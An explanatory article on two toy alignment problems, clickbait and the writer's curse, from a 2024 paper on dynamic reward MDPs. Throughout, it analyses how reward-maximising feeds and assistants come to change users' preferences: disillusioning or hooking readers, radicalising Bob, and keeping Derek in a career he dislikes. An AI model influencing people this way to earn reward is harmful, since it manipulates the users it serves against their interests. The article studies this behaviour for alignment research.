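# Clickbait and the writer's curse: two toy models of AI systems that change people's preferences to earn reward

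## Background: agents that maximise reward when preferences can change

Clickbait and the writer's curse are two decision problems in the theory of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want. Both appear in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. In each problem a system chooses between two actions, one of which changes how a person will rate what the system does afterwards. In the first, a news feed puts its reader off with clickbait. In the second, an assistant talks a man into a writing career that he then dislikes. Both problems are small enough to solve on paper, but the solution depends on which of the person's ratings count, those from before the change or those from after it, because the two differ.

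### Agents, rewards and horizons

The Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses medical treatment as one example. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a patient's condition. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as prescribing a drug. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and higher is better.

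A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. Following a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, the full record of states and actions, and every trajectory has a total reward. An agent that maximises reward is simply one whose policy has the highest expected total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here π is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the transitions. H is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward.

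The best policy can depend on the horizon. Suppose one drug yields a reward of 3 today and 1 on every later day, while a slower drug yields nothing today and 4 on every later day. Over one day, the fast drug yields more, 3 compared with 0. Over two days, both yield 4, and over three days the slow drug yields more, 8 compared with 5. Many textbooks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent with a factor of 0 as completely myopic, because only the immediate reward matters. Carroll and colleagues don't discount rewards and simply add them up over H steps.

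### When the reward comes from a person

In a board game, the rules fix what counts as winning, and no move can change it. A news feed or an assistant gets its reward from people's clicks or approval, or from a reward model fitted to their judgements. The core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, is fitting such a reward model and then training the chatbot to score well on it. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a central premise of RLHF is that people can give stable judgements of a model's behaviour on the spot.

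But people's judgements change, which causes two difficulties. Carroll and colleagues illustrate both with Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. An assistant that is supposed to satisfy Alice's preferences now has two sets to choose from, and this would be true even if it had no effect on her.

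The other problem is that the assistant can change what Alice wants. Suppose the developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction. If soothing her worries brings more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well, the best policy is to soothe her. Alice ends up content with her fast food, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that interaction with a system can change what people want, either intentionally or as a by-product of optimisation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that a personalised assistant takes the currently inferred preferences as its target, so personalisation doesn't remove the problem.

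### The dynamic reward MDP

To describe both troubles in one model, Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP: a decision problem in which the person's reward function can change and the system can change it. It is a tuple of five parts,

$$M=\langle \mathcal{S},\ \Theta,\ \mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{T},\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

The states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$ are the same as before. Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ now describes how both the outside world and the person change, so an action can affect either or both. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. An ordinary MDP is the special case with a single θ.

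A cognitive state θ is everything in a person that affects how they rate the system's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. The paper covers only cognitive states that some policy can bring about. This excludes the perfectly informed and impartial self found in some moral philosophy, unless a policy could produce it.

Each $R_\theta$ assigns a reward to every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in some other cognitive state. The paper's first example depends on this. In it, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. Usual Bob rates doing nothing 10 and the conspiracy theories −100, while Bob the believer rates doing nothing −100 and the conspiracy theories 100. Both sets of ratings apply to all steps, whichever state Bob is in at the time.

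Carroll and colleagues chose a practical definition for these numbers. A person's reward function in cognitive state θ is whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would output if engineers ran it on the person in that state. Current methods do not cleanly separate what people value from what they believe or feel. A method may output a reward function that favours clickbait because people click on it, or one that favours losing at chess because the player is weak. The paper therefore uses the term "cognitive states" instead of the narrower "preferences".

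Under this definition, the model may register a new reward function when nothing about a person's tastes has changed, as when someone who has just eaten breakfast rates a second breakfast low. The authors admit that it seems strange to count hunger or a corrected belief in this way. They defend the definition by arguing that a person's one "true" reward function can't be obtained. A method would have to remove every bias from human feedback, which earlier theoretical work shows to be impossible in general, or someone would have to put the person into an ideal frame of mind before asking. So a gap will remain between what methods learn and what people truly want (if there is such a thing), and ratings will at least appear to change.

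### Disagreement between cognitive states, and objectives

Fix one cognitive state and let it rate every step, whatever state the person is really in at the time. The expected total is

$$EU_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_\theta(0)+R_\theta(1)+\cdots+R_\theta(H-1)\big]$$

where $R_\theta(t)$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, the rating that cognitive state θ gives to step t.

A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if no other policy has a higher $EU_\theta$. It is the policy the person would pick if only their present judgement counted. With a horizon of three steps, the optimal policy for usual Bob is to do nothing throughout, which he scores at 30, and the optimal policy for the believer is to show conspiracy theories throughout, which he scores at 300.

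A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because of the particular ratings. If Bob as a believer also preferred the system to do nothing, there would be no ambiguity.

Where there is ambiguity, the designer has to choose an *objective*, the rule that determines which cognitive state's ratings are added up to score a whole interaction. Formally, an objective is a function U(ξ) that assigns a number to each complete trajectory ξ, which now includes the cognitive states as well as the states and actions. A policy is optimal under U if it has the highest possible expected score.

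The choice makes a large difference even for Bob. When the system shows him conspiracy theories at all three steps, the total depends on which Bob rates them. If Bob rates each step as he is at that step, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If Bob as he was at the start rates all three, the total is −300. If Bob as he is at the end rates them, it is 300. If the system does nothing, Bob never changes, so the total is 30 under all three methods.

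Someone who knows MDPs may object that this machinery is unnecessary, since one could make θ part of the state and write a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that one would still have to choose an objective. The obvious reward function rates each step by the cognitive state at that moment, and using it means choosing one objective, usually without arguing for it. If the function is left unspecified, the choice is still open. The reply seems right, and a theorem in the paper supports it. For any U, sensible or terrible, one can build an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies by storing the whole history in the state and giving U(ξ) as a single reward at the end.

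### Influence and influence incentives

To judge whether a system influenced someone, the paper compares what happens with what would have happened under the *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, where the system does nothing at every step. The person may still change under this policy. The probabilities of the possible sequences of cognitive states under inaction form the *natural reward evolution*, which describes how the person's ratings would have developed without the system.

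A policy *influences* the person if it gives those sequences of cognitive states different probabilities than inaction would. By this definition, preventing a change that would have happened under inaction is also influence. The paper writes the sequence as $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{H-1}$, which leaves out the cognitive state that the last action produces. In its one-step examples, however, a change in that state counts as influence, so it makes sense to include it.

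An objective creates an *influence incentive* when every optimal policy influences the person. If any optimal policy leaves the person's course unchanged, there is no such incentive. Over three steps, there is an incentive to influence Bob if he rates each moment as he is then, or if his final self rates everything, but not if his usual, initial self does.

Despite the word "incentive", the definition doesn't require the system to aim at influencing the person. For example, a designer might reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to change the person, the system has an influence incentive under this definition, although the reward has nothing to do with the person. Earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues used a narrower idea, roughly that the agent could do better or worse if it could set the person's reward function directly. Carroll and colleagues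 chose the wider one because accidental influence can also do harm. Their definition is also neutral about whether influence is good or bad. A good teacher influences a pupil, and whether influence amounts to manipulation is a separate question.

The weak point is the definition of inaction. A news feed has to show something, so the modeller must decide what counts as doing nothing. In the clickbait problem, the authors treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

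### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose ratings should count. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is again the rating that cognitive state θ gives to step t, and $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states.

| Objective | The best policy maximises | Who rates |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]$ | the person as they are at each step |
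| Final reward | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(t)\right]$ | the person as they are at the end |
| Initial reward | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(t)\right]$ | the person as they were at the start |
| Natural reward | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)\right]$ | the person as they would have been at each step under inaction |
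| Constrained real-time reward | the real-time sum, using only policies with $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$ | the person as they are at each step |
| Myopic reward | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]$, for one step at a time | the person as they are at that step |
| Privileged reward | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(t)\right]$ | one cognitive state θ\*, which the designer picks |
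| ParetoUD | no single sum: $EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ must hold for every θ, and no other policy that meets this condition may be better for some θ and worse for none | every reachable cognitive state |

"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, the requirement that the policy score at least as high as inaction under the preferences of every cognitive state. "Pareto" is the economists' term for an outcome that cannot be improved for one party without loss to another. Here the parties are possible selves of one person. ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward do not quite fit the definition of an objective as a score for trajectories, because both restrict which policies are allowed, and neither restriction can be checked from a single trajectory.

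### Solving the problems without training anything

Carroll and colleagues don't train agents. They specify the ratings and transitions, treat both as known, and compute the best policy under each objective. Chen and colleagues call this planning, as distinct from learning, the harder task of approximating the best policy from samples without an accurate description of the environment. For problems this small, planning is a short procedure that finds the best action for every situation at the last step, uses the resulting values to find the best actions one step earlier, and continues back to the start. The resulting policy can depend on the state, the cognitive state and the number of steps left, so the model assumes that the system always has access to the person's cognitive state.

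So when the paper says that Alice's assistant "learned" to soothe her, it means that a successful learner would converge to this behaviour. A real system might never try the action that changes the person, or might see too little data to discover that it earns more reward. The paper argues that assuming full knowledge strengthens its conclusion, because the question of whose ratings should count remains even when the ratings are known with certainty. This is a fair point about the choice of objective, but it leaves open how often a trained system would find the policy that maximises reward.

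## The two environments and where they come from

In both problems, the person can be in either of two cognitive states. The user in clickbait rates what the feed shows, while Derek, the man in the writer's curse, rates the life he is leading.

The ratings in the tables below are illustrative, except for the −10 for each step that Derek spends as an unhappy poet, which comes from Carroll and colleagues. With these ratings, the best policies for the two problems are the same as the ones they report.

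### Clickbait

A recommender system repeatedly chooses which item to show a user. It usually earns reward for clicks, which reflect what tempted the user at that moment. Users click on exaggerated headlines even when the articles don't live up to them, and the harm comes later, when they have learned not to trust the feed. Carroll and colleagues simplify this to a choice between ordinary news and clickbait at every step.

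The outside world never changes, so the problem has only one state. Only the user can change, from *normal* at the start to *disillusioned*. News doesn't change the user. Clickbait makes a normal user disillusioned from the next step on, and nothing the feed does afterwards restores their trust. Real users might regain trust after a few weeks of decent articles, but making the change permanent keeps the calculations short.

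| | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Normal user's rating | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned user's rating | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on a normal user | none | becomes disillusioned |
| Effect on a disillusioned user | none | none |

Suppose the feed shows news, then clickbait twice, then news again.

| Step | User at this step | Feed shows | Normal user's rating | Disillusioned user's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
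| 1 | normal | news | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | normal | clickbait | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | disillusioned | clickbait | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | disillusioned | news | 5 | 1 |

At step 1 the user reads some news and nothing changes. At step 2 they click on the clickbait and rate it 8, the highest rating in the problem, so they see nothing wrong yet. The harm first appears at step 3, when they rate the same kind of item 0. At step 4 the feed returns to news, but the user now distrusts everything in it and gives 1 to an article they would have rated 5 at the start. If the user rates each step as it happens, the ratings add up to 5 + 8 + 0 + 1 = 14. The normal user's ratings of the same four steps add up to 26, and the disillusioned user's add up to 2.

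Any four ratings give the same best policies under all eight objectives, as long as they keep the same order. From highest to lowest, that order is the normal user's rating of clickbait, the normal user's rating of news, the disillusioned user's rating of news and the disillusioned user's rating of clickbait.

The ratings stand for whatever a reward-learning method would output, so the 8 means only that a normal user responds better to clickbait than to news. Clickbait could still be worse for that user, and few people would say they prefer it.

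Disillusionment also looks more like a change in belief than a change in taste, since the user has learned that the headlines are unreliable. Carroll and colleagues count changes in either as changes of cognitive state, but the difference gives some reason to trust the normal user's ratings less, because they seem to rest on the mistaken belief that the headlines are reliable.

### Doing nothing in a news feed

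The inaction baseline is easy to define for Derek, because the assistant can leave him alone. For the feed, Carroll and colleagues chose news as the baseline because they expect a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, to show it by default.

This reason holds only if people upvote by a different standard from the one behind the 8. The normal user in the problem rates clickbait above news, so if upvotes followed those ratings, the default feed would be full of clickbait. Real users could well upvote by a different standard, perhaps because they click before reading the article and vote afterward, but the model doesn't represent this.

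The default could just as easily be a feed that picks between news and clickbait by tossing a coin. The user would then still be normal after four steps only if all four tosses came up news, a chance of 1 in 16, so by that baseline the user would probably become disillusioned anyway. If the default were clickbait, showing news would count as influencing the user. Carroll and colleagues recommend extra caution about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define, which is sensible but doesn't settle which baseline to use.

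### Clickbait as an economic problem

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) also models clickbait, using a game between content creators in which the content changes and the users stay the same. Two or more creators each make one item and decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into "gaming tricks" such as clickbait headlines. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and each user has a fixed type that represents their tolerance of tricks.

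The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement score among those the user would be willing to consume, meaning those with a utility of at least zero for that user. A creator gains 1 if the platform recommends their item, and pays the cost of making it either way.

Because utility must be at least zero, an item's quality limits how many tricks it can contain. If a user's utility is quality minus tricks, the user walks away from an item with a quality of 2 once it has more than 2 units of tricks, so a creator who wants to add more has to add quality as well. Immorlica and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, items of higher quality typically contain more tricks. They find the same correlation in a Twitter dataset.

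Some of their other results are more surprising. The average quality of what users consume can fall when tricks take creators more effort. Once creators have adapted to the rule, recommending by engagement can produce less engagement than recommending by quality. It can even leave users worse off than recommending at random from the items they would accept.

Users in this model can judge an item perfectly before they open it, an acknowledged simplification, and they never become disillusioned, however much clickbait they meet. The model also gives each user a fixed utility, separate from engagement, which makes clear in what sense tricks are bad for users. The problem in Carroll and colleagues has no such measure, only the ratings of a normal user and a disillusioned one, who disagree about whether clickbait is better than news. However, the economic model leaves out the loss of trust, which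 is the main harm in the smaller problem. The two models describe different harms from clickbait, and a result about one doesn't carry over to the other.

### The writer's curse

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will dislike the life.

This problem has two outside states, in which Derek is or isn't a poet, and two cognitive states, *ambitious* and *unhappy*. He starts out ambitious and not a poet. The assistant can influence him or do nothing. Whatever his current state, influence makes him an unhappy poet at the next step. If the assistant does nothing, he is ambitious and not a poet at the next step.

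| | Poet | Not a poet |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious Derek's rating of each step | +10 | 0 |
| Unhappy Derek's rating of each step | −10 | 0 |
| Action that leads here | influence | do nothing |
| Derek's cognitive state once here | unhappy | ambitious |

Derek's ratings in each step depend on his state during that step, and the assistant's action takes effect one step later. Encouraging him earns no reward in itself. Suppose the assistant does nothing at first, then influences him twice, then does nothing again.

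| Step | Derek at this step | Assistant | Ambitious Derek's rating | Unhappy Derek's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not a poet, ambitious | does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | not a poet, ambitious | influences him | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | poet, unhappy | influences him | +10 | −10 |
| 4 | poet, unhappy | does nothing | +10 | −10 |

For the first two steps, Derek wants to be a poet but isn't one. The assistant's push at step 2 makes him a poet by step 3, and he finds that he hates it. The assistant pushes again, so he is still a poet at step 4. It then stops pushing, and after the last step Derek is no longer a poet and wants to be one again. Ambitious Derek's ratings add up to +20 and unhappy Derek's to −20. If he rates each step as it happens, the total is also −20, because he is unhappy at both steps he spends as a poet.

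The assistant's last action comes too late to change what happens at any of the four steps, but it determines which version of Derek looks back on them at the end.

Unlike the disillusioned user, Derek can change back, and he remains a poet only as long as the assistant keeps pushing him. A more important difference is that Derek is never an ambitious poet. Only two of the four possible combinations of occupation and cognitive state ever occur, so ambitious Derek gives +10 to a poet's life without ever living it. The best policies would be the same for any positive rating from ambitious Derek and any negative rating from unhappy Derek.

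The name "writer's curse" resembles the "winner's curse" of auction theory, but the two have little in common. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated it most, and so often pays too much. Derek hasn't overestimated anything, since he wanted to be a poet even if it didn't make him happy.

### Parfit's poet

Derek's story comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984, p. 157), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted most of all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. As an older man he has no desire to be one, though he thinks no less of poetry. He asks whether the old desire gives him any reason to write poems now.

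The question depends on a distinction Parfit draws a few pages earlier. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. If the desire has gone, they lose nothing by not swimming. Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and coming to hope strongly that her life's ambitions succeed, while knowing that the hope will soon fade. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares when it happens. His wish to be a poet was also unconditional, so he can't dismiss it just by pointing out that he no longer has it.

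Parfit is arguing against the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever is best for them over their whole life. He combines it with the view that what is best for people is to have their desires fulfilled. A defender of the theory would normally say that it makes no difference when a person has a desire, since all parts of a life count equally. This implies that the middle-aged Parfit has a strong reason to write poems because he wanted to for so many years, even though he no longer wants to. He thinks most people would find this hard to believe.

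The defender could reply that past desires don't count. But then timing matters after all, and it becomes harder to explain why people must give full weight now to desires they will have only in the future. If a desire can stop counting because it is past, it might also not count yet because it is in the future.

Parfit grants that people can usually ignore an old desire if it rested on values they have since rejected. A former believer in some cause, for example, needn't keep supporting it. Parfit chose his own example to rule out this exception. He still thinks poetry is worthwhile, but his interest has moved elsewhere.

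Parfit uses the dilemma to support a rival, the Present-aim Theory, on which a person's reasons come from what they want or value at the time of acting. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper attributes to Parfit the thesis that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about, and questions his case for it.

Carroll and colleagues changed Parfit's story to ask what an assistant should do for a man, rather than what the man has reason to do for himself. In Parfit's version, the man's desire to be a poet faded with time and left him indifferent. In theirs, Derek loses the ambition by fulfilling it, comes to dislike being a poet, and regains the ambition as soon as he stops. These changes sharpen the conflict, because fulfilling the old desire now leaves Derek in a life he dislikes.

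The paper keeps the unconditional desire by building it into the ratings. Ambitious Derek gives +10 to every step he spends as a poet, including steps at which he will be miserable. If his ambition were conditional on his still having it, like the wish to swim, he would have no reason to rate those steps above 0, and the two Dereks' ratings would no longer conflict.

The same thought casts doubt on the clickbait problem, where the normal user rates clickbait 8 at every step, even steps at which they would already be disillusioned and get nothing out of it. Parfit observes that many desires are implicitly conditional when people expect their fulfilment to bring satisfaction, and a taste for clickbait is surely one of these. A normal user who thought about it would hardly want a feed full of clickbait for a later self who can't stand it. The 8 is still plausible as a forecast of what a reward-learning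 method would output, since such a method might fit a function to clicks and apply it to every later step. But it is much less convincing than Derek's +10 as an account of what the user wants for their future.

### Chasing a current rating and serving an old one

In clickbait, the feed harms the user by showing them whatever they rate highest at the moment, which makes their later ratings worse. The assistant in the writer's curse instead harms Derek by acting on an old rating. It keeps him in poetry because he used to want it, even though he rates that life −10 when he is living it.

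This makes the problems more useful together than apart. A designer who knew only about clickbait might conclude that systems should respond less to passing impulses and more to people's settled wishes, but Derek's ambition is very settled, and an assistant that keeps acting on it keeps him unhappy. If the designer knew only about Derek, they might decide that a system should always follow the person's latest ratings, which a feed that counts clicks already does.

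The claim that the system does harm is easier to accept for clickbait than for Derek. He wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and someone who cares deeply about poetry may think he should stick with it. Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable for a system to keep someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal that person no longer holds. They also say that their verdicts on the examples are normative judgements that readers may object to. The examples don't have to be realistic or common for their purposes, because a single case is enough to show that an objective can fail.

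It is unclear how often later researchers use these two problems rather than the framework around them. On his website, Carroll describes his general work on preference change in "the language of DR-MDPs", not in terms of either example. *Constructive Alignment* also frames the problem generally, as controlling how a person's preferences develop over time.

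## Rewarding what the person values at each moment

The main argument for real-time reward is that the person living through each moment is in the best position to rate it. If Derek spends a Tuesday as an unhappy poet, ambitious Derek would give that day +10, but unhappy Derek is the one who has to live through it.

The objective also has practical advantages. The designer doesn't have to decide which version of a person is wisest, and people can change their minds, since the system earns nothing more by providing something once they stop enjoying it. Myopic reward uses the same ratings but gives no weight to how an action will change later ratings.

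### Recommenders trained on clicks

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google recommender that learns by reinforcement from logs of clicks and of how long users stay with an item. These signals depend on each user's frame of mind at the time. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the system maximises their sum over many steps, it is roughly maximising real-time reward.

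The match depends on some generous assumptions. A user's history has to reveal their cognitive state, so that the system can tell a trusting user from a disillusioned one. Users in the same state have to change in the same ways, and the training data has to cover the states that the system will meet later. When these conditions fail, the system learns from data that mixes different people and moods. Carroll and colleagues expect such a system to still have influence incentives, but less predictable ones.

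A bigger gap is that the moral argument is about how a moment feels to the person living it, while a click usually comes before the user has read the article. Someone can support real-time reward and still think clicks are a terrible measure of what a person values in the moment.

Most recommenders have been closer to myopic reward. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2019) write in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* that most practical systems estimate immediate engagement and ignore the long-term effects of recommendations on users' behavior. Carroll and colleagues put ordinary RLHF for chatbots in the same group if each reply counts as one step, because training usually scores only the next reply. A chatbot trained on the sum of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings given after every reply in a conversation would be closer to real-time reward.

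### Clickbait with and without foresight

With a horizon of four steps, the feed can show clickbait early, late or never. Once the user is disillusioned, the feed's best option is to show news, which then earns 1 per step.

| Feed shows | User's ratings at the time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| news three times, then clickbait | 5 + 5 + 5 + 8 | 23 |
| always news | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 | 20 |
| news twice, clickbait, news | 5 + 5 + 8 + 1 | 19 |
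| news, clickbait, news twice | 5 + 8 + 1 + 1 | 15 |
| clickbait, then news three times | 8 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 11 |
| always clickbait | 8 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 8 |

Under real-time reward, the best policy is to show news until the last step and then show clickbait. Each step of delay before the first clickbait adds 4 to the total, because a news item earns 5 from a normal user and only 1 from a disillusioned one. The myopic policy shows clickbait at the first step, because clickbait earns 8 and news earns 5. After that, news earns 1 and clickbait earns 0, so it shows news. Its total is 11, less than half of what the best policy earns.

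The feed shows clickbait at the end because the user's disillusionment comes too late to affect any rating that counts. Carroll and colleagues also consider a system that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, takes one action, and then plans again. If such a feed looks at least two steps ahead, it always shows news, because it plans clickbait only for the last step and makes a new plan before reaching it.

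Another way to remove the final step is to let the interaction go on forever and shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, so that a rating t steps from now counts γ<sup>t</sup> times its value. Showing news forever is then worth 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + …, which adds up to 5/(1 − γ). Showing clickbait now and news afterwards is worth 8 now plus 1 at every later step. News is better when

$$\frac{5}{1-\gamma} \;>\; 8+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

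Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 5 > 8 − 7γ, so news is better when γ is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. Policies that delay clickbait don't need a separate check, because the feed has the same choice at every step while the user is normal. If news is better at one such step, it is better at all of them.

A discount factor of 3/7 is very low, since a rating five steps ahead would count for about 1.4% of its value. A feed therefore needs to give future ratings only a little weight to avoid this kind of clickbait.

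### How a learner picks up either habit

*Q-learning*, a standard learning method, starts without knowing the ratings. It keeps an estimate Q(θ, a) of how much reward will follow if the system takes action a while the person is in cognitive state θ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(\theta,a)\;\leftarrow\;Q(\theta,a)+\eta\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\theta',a')-Q(\theta,a)\right]$$

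Here r is the rating the system has just received, θ′ is the person's next cognitive state, and η is the learning rate. Since nothing in the clickbait problem is random, η can be 1. Each update then replaces the old estimate with the new rating plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state.

Suppose a myopic learner (γ = 0) and one with some foresight (γ = 1/2) both start with all their estimates at 0 and have the same five experiences with two users.

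| Update | User | Feed shows | Rating | New estimate, γ = 0 | New estimate, γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, normal | clickbait | 8 | 8 | 8 + ½ × 0 = 8 |
| 2 | Ana, disillusioned | news | 1 | 1 | 1 + ½ × 0 = 1 |
| 3 | Ben, normal | news | 5 | 5 | 5 + ½ × 8 = 9 |
| 4 | Ben, normal | news | 5 | 5 | 5 + ½ × 9 = 9.5 |
| 5 | Ben, normal | clickbait | 8 | 8 | 8 + ½ × 1 = 8.5 |

For a normal user, the myopic learner now estimates the value of clickbait at 8 and news at 5. More experience won't change either estimate, so it will keep favoring clickbait. The learner with foresight estimates news at 9.5 and clickbait at 8.5, and with more data these estimates approach 10 and 9. It began to favor news at update 3, which took into account that Ben would still be normal at the next step, when he could get clickbait worth 8. Later updates replace this with the value of continuing to show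 him news.

A learner that accounts for future rewards can still settle on the wrong item if it never experiments. Suppose a feed with γ = 1/2 always shows the item with the highest estimate, and happens to try clickbait on its first normal user. Clickbait now has an estimate of 8, while news, which the feed has never shown to a normal user, is still at 0. The feed therefore shows every new user clickbait first. The estimate for clickbait rises to 9 and the one for news never changes, so the feed continues to do this even though it is suboptimal under its own objective. The usual fix is to show a random item occasionally. Learning from old logs carries a similar risk, because they record reactions only to what earlier versions of the recommender showed.

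### Leaving Derek alone

Real-time reward also handles the writer's curse well. If the assistant influences Derek at all four steps, he rates the first step 0, because he isn't a poet yet, and the other three −10 each, for a total of −30. If it does nothing, the total is 0, and no policy scores higher. Influencing him only at the last step also scores 0, but the assistant has no influence incentive, because doing nothing is just as good.

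Myopic reward does worse. A push takes effect only at the next step, so a myopic assistant gets the same reward whether it pushes Derek or leaves him alone. When policies tie, Carroll and colleagues list the least desirable one, which here is constant influence. A myopic assistant could easily keep Derek in a life that he rates −10 every day.

### When a longer horizon does harm

Foresight improves the outcome in both problems, but making the horizon as long as possible can go wrong, as a small change to the clickbait user shows. Suppose clickbait permanently hooks the user instead of disillusioning them. A normal user rates news 5 and clickbait 3, while a hooked user rates news 0 and clickbait 8.

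| Horizon | Always news | Always clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 19 |
| 4 | 20 | 27 |

A myopic feed shows this user news, which they prefer. A feed that looks two or more steps ahead gives up 2 points at the first step to make the user rate clickbait 8. In an endless interaction, hooking the user earns more reward when 3 + 8γ/(1 − γ) > 5/(1 − γ), or γ > 2/5.

The user who loses trust gets news only if γ is above 3/7, and the user who gets hooked keeps getting news only if γ is below 2/5. Since 2/5 is smaller than 3/7, no discount factor keeps clickbait away from both. With other ratings, some discount factors could work for both users, but a designer would have to know about each kind of influence to find them. Carroll and colleagues describe the same danger with a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to remove clickbait, with the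 result that fostering addiction earns the system more reward.

Their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories has the same shape as the hooked user, but the stakes are higher. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 from usual Bob once and 100 from Bob the believer at each of the other steps, or 100(H − 2) in total. Doing nothing earns 10H. With a horizon of two, that is 0 against 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. From three steps on, influence wins, and with ten it wins by 800 to 100. (One table in the paper's appendix lists influence as the best choice at every horizon, but Bob's ratings rule that out.)

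A longer horizon can also make new kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty steps to wear someone down, a system trained on ten-step interactions has no opportunity to learn how. In such cases a short horizon does offer some protection.

The incentive to influence someone needn't steadily rise or fall as the horizon gets longer. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, falling by 1 each step after that. Influence takes two steps to work, so it is impossible with a horizon of one. It is possible but earns less than doing nothing at horizons of two to five, is the best policy from six to fifteen, and earns less again from sixteen onwards. The paper also constructs a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and never at an even one. According to the paper, this case is unlikely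 to arise in practice, but it rules out any general rule that longer or shorter horizons are safer.

### Theorem 1

One general result holds for a restricted class of problems, which Carroll and colleagues call *2-reward* DR-MDPs. In these problems, nothing is random, and the person starts in the original cognitive state and has only one other, the influenced state. The person enters the influenced state only when the system takes a particular influence action in a particular outside state that the system can reach, and the person can't return to the original state. Both versions of the clickbait problem are 2-reward.

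Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless interaction. Write $\theta_0$ for the original cognitive state, $\theta_\Delta$ for the influenced one, $s_0$ for the starting state and $s'_\Delta$ for the outside state just after the influence. Theorem 1 says that if there is a policy π with

$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta,\theta_\Delta)\;-\;\max_{\pi'\ \text{never influences}}\bar r(\pi', s_0,\theta_0)\;>\;\epsilon$$

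for some positive ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In plain terms, if the influenced person can give higher ratings in the long run than the original person ever would, a system that looks far enough ahead will influence them.

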